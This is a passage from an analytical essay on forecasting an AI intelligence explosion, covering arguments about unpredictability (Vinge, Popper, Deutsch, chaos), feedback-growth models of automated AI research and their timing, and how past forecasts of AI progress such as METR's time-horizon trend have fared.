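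These general predictions are of limited use to people who have to live through the event, because they leave out what those people would most want to know. A machine that gathers resources might share them, leave humanity alone or take everything. Even the expansion into space is open to doubt. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an outward explosion, in which more and more matter is turned into computers, from an inward one, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient at computing. He observes that people have lately explored virtual worlds more than new real ones, partly because the deep sea and outer space are so expensive to reach. An inward explosion would be interesting to watch, but in an outward one people would have to compete for resources and would lose, and eventually they could not even flee.

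### The view from outside and from inside

Hutter, an AI researcher who was then at the Australian National University, also asks what a singularity would look like to outsiders, the ordinary people who watch it, and to insiders, the software minds who take part. At first, outsiders would see factories build better computers from the insiders' designs. Before long, life inside would be too fast to follow. If it ran a million times faster than human life, about 2,700 years of its history would pass in one day outside. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up.

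Even then they could measure coarse statistical properties, such as the heat the computers give off. Hutter doubts they would still recognise what they saw as intelligence. One of his reasons, from information theory, is that a society that runs on information has a strong motive to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone without the key.

Insiders might not notice an explosion. If every mind and process in their world speeds up equally, a day still feels like a day to them, and inventions appear about as often as before by their own clocks. They might predict their next year about as well as people today predict theirs.

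A prediction horizon therefore depends on where the observer stands. Mike Lorrey, a participant in the 1998 debate, concluded that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people whose intelligence grew along the way would see further ahead. Vinge agreed that for a person who became more than human, "horizon" would be the better word. But he still preferred "singularity", partly because it is doubtful that the same person persists through a very large or fast change. He wrote that one could argue a child is just an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that "horizon" did not seem the right image.

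In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney was more hopeful about what people who remain as they are could foresee. Vinge's followers liked to say that posthumans would be as far above people as people are above insects. Finney replied that insects predict people reasonably well in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding human society. People might likewise be able to work out a few simple and important things about minds far beyond their own.

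However, insects evolved these instincts over many generations, as those that reacted badly to large animals left fewer offspring. People would have no such history with a superintelligence, and even a cockroach's instincts are little help against a poison that no cockroach has encountered before. Finney's comparison shows that a simple mind can sometimes predict a much more complex one, but it does not show that people could do so in time.

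### Predicting tomorrow's knowledge

Popper's argument against predicting history applies even if no mind is smarter than a human. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He dedicated it to the victims of the "fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny" (Marcuse, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, 1959). In the preface, Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

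It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history, especially where AI is concerned. The key step in Popper's argument is the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper, uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made the discovery then, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Mises Wire, a website on economics and philosophy, also reads Popper as saying that the idea of already having tomorrow's knowledge is contradictory.

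Popper did not regard this short version as a full proof. His longer proof aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, and that a society of such predictors cannot either. If he was right, a superintelligence could not predict its own later discoveries.

Popper ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under given conditions. Critics still thought he had chosen a convenient target, and Marcuse objected in a review that Popper had constructed "historicism" selectively so that he could link it with totalitarianism. But this objection does not affect the logic of Popper's argument, which bears on AI because AI progress depends on new knowledge at nearly every step.

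A better objection is that Popper's argument covers what people will discover, but not how fast. Describing a discovery in full means making it, but someone can predict that engineers will double the power of computers within two years without knowing how they will do it. Hutter noted in 2012 that computing power had doubled about every year and a half for 50 years. That is a roughly ten-billionfold increase, and it took many inventions that nobody had thought of at the start. Vinge largely based his dates for the singularity on this "amazingly steady curve".

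A steady rate of progress may not continue. Transpolitica objects that software breakthroughs do not follow a simple exponential curve. Neural networks were a fringe activity in AI research before 2012 and dominated it a few years later. Transpolitica adds that human-level AI might need a dozen more conceptual breakthroughs, or only one that solves several problems at once.

Whether Popper's argument matters for timing therefore depends on how progress comes about. If it is the sum of thousands of small inventions, the total can grow smoothly because some come early and others late. This averaging doesn't help much when progress depends on one or two big ideas, and nobody can say when those will come. Human researchers produced the steady growth of the past, so there is less reason to expect the same rate if AI systems take over the research.

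In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch draws a more radical conclusion than Popper. He separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what is not yet knowable. In his example of Russian roulette, the player does not know what will happen but does know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so people do not know even the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Deutsch points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they could not even have considered them unlikely.

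If Deutsch is right, his argument would undermine forecasts as well as predictions. But a forecaster can assign probabilities without listing every possible invention. Either AI systems will be able to do AI research without human help by the end of 2028 or they will not, and these two possibilities cover all futures, including those with inventions nobody can imagine today. Deutsch can still ask where the probabilities come from, since there are no chambers to count, as there are in a revolver. The best available test is whether people who give such forecasts are right about as often as they expect. This test works only for questions that somebody can state now and check later. Deutsch's objection still stands for changes so strange that nobody yet has the concepts to ask about them.

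Deutsch disagrees with Vinge, though, because he regards people as universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. On his view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could not have ideas that humans could never understand. Someone can therefore accept that future knowledge is unpredictable and still reject the claim that superintelligence would be incomprehensible.

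### Small causes and stable averages

A third argument, which does not depend on superior minds or new knowledge, is that an influence too small for anyone to notice can have enormous results. In an essay of 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called the points where this happens "singular points". His examples, which Transpolitica quotes, include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest on fire and a "little word" that starts a war. A traveller on a ridge between two valleys may end up in either because of an imperceptible deviation, and nobody can predict which. Transpolitica treats the approach to superintelligent AI as such a point and concludes that people have to act before they lose their influence over it.

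Maxwell's ridge is a special place, and away from it small deviations do not matter much. In a chaotic system, they matter nearly all the time. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, define chaos by the exponential growth of uncertainty. If e₀ is the error in the first measurement and the error doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/d)

If the error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the useful prediction by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring the starting state perfectly. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

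Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 10 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Simple chaotic systems also have stable statistics, even though their exact paths can't be predicted far ahead.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even statistical prediction fails. In one, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In the other, a system can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. The world after an intelligence explosion could have both problems. Past averages might no longer apply, and small initial differences, such as which system became dominant, might lead to different lasting conditions. People would also live through only one such explosion, so knowing the average outcome of many would be little comfort.

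The years before an intelligence explosion look more like the climate than the weather. Many researchers in competing organisations work on similar problems, so if one group misses an idea, another will probably find it. Vinge relied on this when he argued that a ban on smarter machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. If he was right, a chance event could decide which company builds them first without changing the date much. Such accidents matter more where only two or three organisations can afford the work.

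A powerful AI system might also make small causes less important. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that expert pinball players succeed by keeping the ball where they can control it, even though its path is chaotic. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish beats weaker opponents whatever moves they play. If a capable system steers events towards a fixed goal, it will correct for many disturbances that would otherwise change the result. Chance would then have the most influence earlier, while people and competing systems are still determining the goal. Vinge compared the start of a singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can set off. He wrote that people can choose the push but may not be able to tell which one is right.

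### How far the arguments reach

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that there is a 30 percent chance that a leading AI system can train its own successor without human help by the end of 2027, and about a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. After that, he expects a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

His forecast is based on what AI systems can already do. For example, Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. In May 2025 its best model made the training 2.9 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

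Clark also has an answer to Popper's argument. He thinks that AI research consists mostly of scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If so, machines could automate most of the field without unforeseeable discoveries. He is not certain of this, which makes his forecast less confident but does not stop him from making one. He says he does not expect automation in 2027 because it may require unorthodox ideas. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign that current methods have a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix.

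Clark does say a little about what comes afterwards. He expects companies with a lot of computing power and few employees, and delays wherever fast software depends on slower physical processes, such as drug trials. He also warns that small errors in controlling AI could accumulate if each system builds the next. A method that works 99.9 percent of the time in each generation would work only about 61 percent of the time over 500 generations. Popper allowed predictions of this kind, which state what would happen under certain conditions.

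A person can forecast the date of an event and call its results unforeseeable without contradiction, because the arguments for unpredictability apply more strongly to some of the four questions than to others.

| Argument | Whether | When | Form | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter minds | No | Only the last stretch | Only the later stages | Most details |
| Undiscovered knowledge | Only if an essential idea is missing | More so the fewer and bigger the missing ideas | Methods nobody has invented | Anything that depends on new inventions |
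| Small causes | Hardly | The exact date | Who gets there first | Which of several lasting conditions |

The argument from smarter minds has little bearing on whether and when a singularity will happen, because people make the decisions until such minds exist. The exception is the last stage before then, when AI systems could be better than people at AI research but not yet superintelligent in other fields. Their choices would then affect both the pace and the design of what follows.

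These points support the earthquake argument more on the size of an intelligence explosion than on its timing. How far the explosion would go before it slowed down depends on discoveries that machines smarter than people would make, so both Vinge's argument and Popper's apply. When it starts depends mainly on people, money and computers that exist now, and on how many new ideas are still missing.

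## How uncertain the date remains when the feedback process is known

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in *Doomsday*, a short article in *Science*, that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. The failed prediction is relevant because their equation has the same form as the one researchers now use for an intelligence explosion.

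Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. In that case the growth rate rises with the number of people. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

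N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. A population that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. On this curve, a hyperbola, each doubling takes about half of the time that is left, so the doublings come faster and faster.

The curve typically missed the estimates by only 7 percent, and the date's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

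The equation did well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993. The gap then grew quickly. The equation predicted that the population would pass 10.3 billion around the start of 2009, but Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

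The fit failed because the feedback changed. Medicine, sanitation and better food had made the population grow by keeping more children alive. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, especially once contraception spread and families moved to cities. *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Cohen dates the peak of the growth rate to the early 1960s, just after the article appeared. Two thousand years of data contained no hint of the coming slowdown. The margin of five and a half years covered the uncertainty in fitting the law to the data but left out the chance that the law would stop holding.

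The curve could not have held to the end in any case. From about May 2025 it required the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. An equation that reaches infinity on a certain date has to fail before that date, but nobody can tell from the equation when it will fail or what will replace it. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster and his co-authors wrote tongue in cheek and expected some limit to intervene. They proposed one, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below that, without any such device having been built.

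### The same law for AI research

Alexander (2019) thinks the singularity was cancelled in 1960. He describes the earlier feedback as a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. The loop weakened when population growth slowed. Alexander suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the loop a mathematical form. This is the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others that imagines millions of digital researchers. It borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

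dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of effective research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra research labour speeds up progress. Doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If E stays the same, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

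Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+e), where e = λ − β and c = k^λ

(Here e stands for the difference, not the number 2.718.) Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of cA^e, so the outcome depends on whether e is positive.

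If e is positive, growth speeds up as software improves, and each doubling of A takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. The lengths of the doublings shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If e is zero, all doublings take equally long, and if it is negative they take longer and longer. In both of these cases infinitely many doublings take forever. The finite time can be calculated exactly. When A follows this law, the quantity A^(−e) falls at the constant speed ec. It starts at A₀^(−e), where A₀ is the quality at the beginning, so it reaches zero after

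T = 1 / (e · c · A₀^e)

and A^(−e) can be zero only if A is infinite.

Researchers usually express the condition through the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which is the productivity of research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Since e = β(r − 1), growth explodes if and only if r is above 1. Von Foerster's population law is the same law with e close to 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes e 0.39 and r about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total, so the equation blows up after about 19 months.

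None of the researchers expects infinite progress. They point out that some problems have to be solved one after another and that hardware can run only so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. The 17 months begin when AI systems take over all AI research, and nobody knows when that will be.

The starting speed is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI system has used about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a human researcher a day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If a workforce of that size appeared quickly, progress could be much faster than it is today from the start, unless something else held it back, and this faster start would shorten every figure in months accordingly.

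### How well anyone knows r

Small differences in r change the date greatly. The times below come from the same calculation, with β at 1.01 and a first doubling that takes four and a half months.

| Returns ratio r | Time from full automation to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.1 | 5.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years |
| 1.39 | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 10 months |

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who argue in an essay for the research group Epoch AI that the debate needs experiments because existing data are so poor. They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are much wider. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

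Estimating r means comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast software has improved, and both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers, but a count of papers on language misses the computer vision research whose ideas also benefit language models. For software, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

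They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. From their figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure has the opposite problem, since it leaves out academic research that OpenAI learned from. Including that research would probably raise r, because academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

The estimated λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists normally expect less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call the high value unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the exponents. The ratio is enough to determine whether growth explodes, but the date depends on e, which is a difference. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the blow-up would take 36 months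 instead of 19.

Computing power could matter even more. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the supply of chips stays roughly fixed while the number of AI researchers soars. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input at a leading company. In a standard economic model, this means dividing their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below 1, so the feedback would fade out.

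Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about getting around the shortage, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need and could continue to do so. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion.

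Another weakness is that the equation treats better researchers as if they were more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who helped create the GPT models. If a large crowd cannot replace one outstanding researcher, smarter AI systems would speed up research more than the equation implies. Chan and colleagues make the same point, but also give a reason why research might speed up less. Software improved while computing power was growing enormously, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from the added chips, and in that case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing.

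Better measurements could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much they achieve. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small AI systems work in large ones. But even good measurements made today would describe steady growth, and the equation was designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research during unsteady growth as an open task.

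### More than one loop

Besides improving software, better AI could help engineers design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that feed one another. In the model, growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

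Additional feedback loops lower the r needed for explosive growth. Suppose each doubling of software quality leads to more and better chips, which increase computing power by half a doubling. The research workforce then grows as A^1.5 instead of A, and the exponent e becomes 1.5λ − β, so growth explodes if r is above 0.67. An r of 0.8 would rule out an explosion in software alone but not in software and chips together. However, designing and manufacturing chips takes years, so this route would probably be slower.

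Competing companies can form a network too. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make the field accelerate itself even if no single organisation could. Someone who measured r inside one company could therefore wrongly rule out an explosion across the industry.

There is also no guarantee that the feedback follows a power of A at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, looks at what happens if it does not. If the speed of progress is some function f(A), the time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all the small steps along the way:

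T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) = A^(1+e) with a positive e, A reaches infinity in a finite time. If f(A) = A · log A, it never does, although its growth rate keeps rising forever. Ord thinks the second case is plausible if, for example, each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, also preferred it, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

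Even a growth rate that keeps rising does not imply that a quantity will become infinite by some date. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would soon become enormous but would never reach infinity. Ord shows that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether a process will reach infinity in finite time, unless we already know the form of the law that governs it.

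### When improvements come at random

Even with the law and both exponents known, the date would be uncertain if progress came in separate steps at unpredictable times. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Xiaoyu Li and colleagues calculate how uncertain it would be. They keep Chan's exponents but replace the smooth flow of progress with individual improvements, each of which multiplies software quality by the same factor. The waits between improvements are random, like those between clicks of a Geiger counter, and become shorter on average as quality rises.

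In this model, chance has no effect on whether growth explodes. An explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the date of an explosion varies a great deal, depending on how large the individual improvements are.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to blow-up | 5 to 95 percent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
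| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

If progress consists of 1 percent steps, hundreds of short and long waits cancel each other out. With tenfold jumps, the first wait alone averages 15 months and could easily be three months or three years. That is why the largest jumps have both the latest average date and the best chance of an explosion within a year. The average for small steps is below the 19 months calculated earlier because progress already speeds up during the first doubling. For the same average time, the date is less certain if improvements vary in size than if they are all equal.

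The question of whether AI advances through thousands of small inventions or a few big ones also came up with Popper's argument. Li and colleagues do not answer it and have no data on the size of a typical improvement. They also leave out shortages of chips and data and assume that the exponents never change. They present their figures as illustrations of the mathematics, explicitly not as forecasts of AI development. The figures do show that someone could know this feedback process perfectly and still be unable to say whether the explosion will come in ten months or in thirty.

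As the date gets closer, the uncertainty shrinks, but not relative to the time left, because after each improvement the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. With doublings, the average time left at the start is 19 months, and the range is 9.7 to 31.9. By the time progress is ten times as fast, the average is 1.9 months and the range is about 1.0 to 3.2. The range is a tenth as wide, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end. Anyone who needs a fixed number of months to respond would therefore have to watch the pace of progress rather than rely on a predicted date. If the improvements are large, most of the time might also pass before an observer could be sure that progress was accelerating.

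Forecasters in this position would have to keep changing their date. They would push it back every week without an improvement and suddenly bring it forward after each improvement. In the simple earthquake model with a constant rate, by contrast, the expected wait is just as long after a year without an earthquake as it was before.

Von Foerster and his co-authors found a similar pattern in their own data. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are about a quarter, a quarter and a seventh of the time remaining at each point. They came from fitting a curve to rough population estimates rather than from random waits, but they should still trouble forecasters, because the predictions would have become ten times as precise over a thousand years while converging on a day when doomsday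 did not occur.

### Why the average wait can be infinite

Li and colleagues also consider the actual situation, in which nobody knows the exponent e exactly. If e is small, the time to blow-up is roughly proportional to 1/e, so halving e roughly doubles the wait. Suppose all small positive values are about equally likely. A value between 0.05 and 0.1 is then half as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2, because the range is half as wide, but the wait is twice as long. Both ranges therefore add the same amount to the average wait, as does the range from 0.025 to 0.05, and so on without end. The average is the sum of infinitely many equal amounts, so it is infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every one of these values.

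The average wait can be infinite even when a long wait is unlikely. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for r that matches the range from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, there is an even chance that the blow-up comes within 17.3 months of full automation, a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. Including the cases in which r is too low, there is a 63 percent chance of a blow-up within five years and a 26 percent chance that none ever happens.

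These percentages are only as reliable as the distribution Li and colleagues chose, and different evidence about r or computing power would change them greatly. But they are forecasts in the strict sense, conditional on the model, and remain meaningful even when the average date does not. A forecaster who is unsure about the exponent can give a median and a range, or the chance of an explosion within a given period.

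### Delays and limits

A better algorithm helps AI research only once a system that uses it is running. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. Li and colleagues show that in their model any such fixed delay, however short, removes the blow-up.

During the next three months, AI systems that are already running do all the research. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress. The following three months start from a higher but still finite level, so progress is finite then too. Only a finite number of such periods fit before any given date, so quality never becomes infinite.

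Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had improved a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, its total improvement would reach about a millionfold half a year later.

Ord reaches the same conclusion from a more general argument. He calls the time one round of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. How much AI improves in each round hardly matters, as long as it can keep improving without limit. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where the time does shrink fast enough. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. After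 four years their speed is infinite, which could not happen if every round took at least a week.

Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Rewriting the instructions around an AI system may take seconds, but training a new system takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Companies can shorten some of these delays, for instance by improving an existing system instead of training a new one, but they probably can't reduce all of them to almost nothing. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI systems take over research from people, continue for a time at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

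This makes the date even less definite, since no point on such a curve corresponds to the moment when the equation becomes infinite. The event could still be harmful. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Premise 1 of the earthquake argument also concerns size, which the feedback law is even less help in predicting. The law contains no upper limit, so something outside it must determine where growth stops. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve and the lack of training data in some fields. Such a limit has almost no effect on growth until AI gets close to it. Two explosions could therefore look the same for most of their course, even if one ended slightly above human ability and the other far beyond it.

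## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most AI forecasters extend the trend of a quantity that has risen steadily, rather than starting from the equations of feedback, and then guess where on the trend line something important will happen. Enough of these forecasts have come due to check their accuracy, which differs between money and computing power, test scores, and milestones such as AI that can do every office job.

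### Money and computing power

Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, calculated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In September 2026 the group reported that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Individual cases differ widely from this average. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

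A trend that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to forecast. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI from the forecasting website Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had a clear answer by then. The forecasters had expected computing power and the number of AI papers to grow faster than they did. Prieto doubts that all of these questions mattered, because some concerned the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

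Forecasters erred in the other direction on revenue, guessing too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it. Their median forecast was that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure that was some months old, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have brought it to only $19 billion.

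### One hour, extended by 20 months

The best-known trend in measured ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. They call the length at which that chance is 50 percent the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes for them.

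In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. November 2026 was 20 months away, so anyone could extend the line:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The forecast got the direction right but was too slow. On the seven-month trend, models would not have reached 27 hours until the end of 2027, about 13 months later than they did. Still, the extended trend was off by fewer than two doublings, while a forecast of no progress would have been off by nearly five.

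A better forecast was available at the time. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the newest models had already improved faster than the long-run trend, but that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, a one-hour time horizon grows to 32 hours in 20 months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on how many years of data the forecaster chose to fit, and there was no way to tell from the data which choice was right. METR now reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and forecasters still have to make that choice.

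The comparison between seven hours and 27 hours is also inexact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure better models. Estimates near the top of a scale are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gives a time horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

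METR had treated the human working time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts, or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend without this assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short, by as much as one person's time differs from another's, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If that also holds for the newest tasks, the 27-hour time horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still well above seven.

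Another weakness is that the same proportional increase in human time can make a task slightly or much harder for an AI, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had just passed the 30-minute point in March 2025, so forecasters could reasonably have expected progress to slow, but it sped up.

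### Test scores and real work

METR needs tasks that a computer or a person can mark as solved or failed, which excludes much real work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, praised the care that went into the tasks. One of them, a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took human experts almost 24 hours on average. But in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he called METR's approach flawed because it measures difficulty by human working time, and he rejected the forecasts that people had drawn from it in 2025.

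Companies have since published figures on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these figures with estimates derived from METR's chart, using the stricter standard of 80 percent success. On work that employees give them, AI models meet this standard for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

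Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. A fixed gap would also matter less than it seems to under exponential growth. If the length of real tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. More seriously, Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months of data are weak evidence of a trend.

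The speed-up may be narrower than the charts suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. METR added tasks that require judgement, and according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. However, the newest models' attempts were "borderline above the bar", while attempts from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

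### Tournaments and surveys

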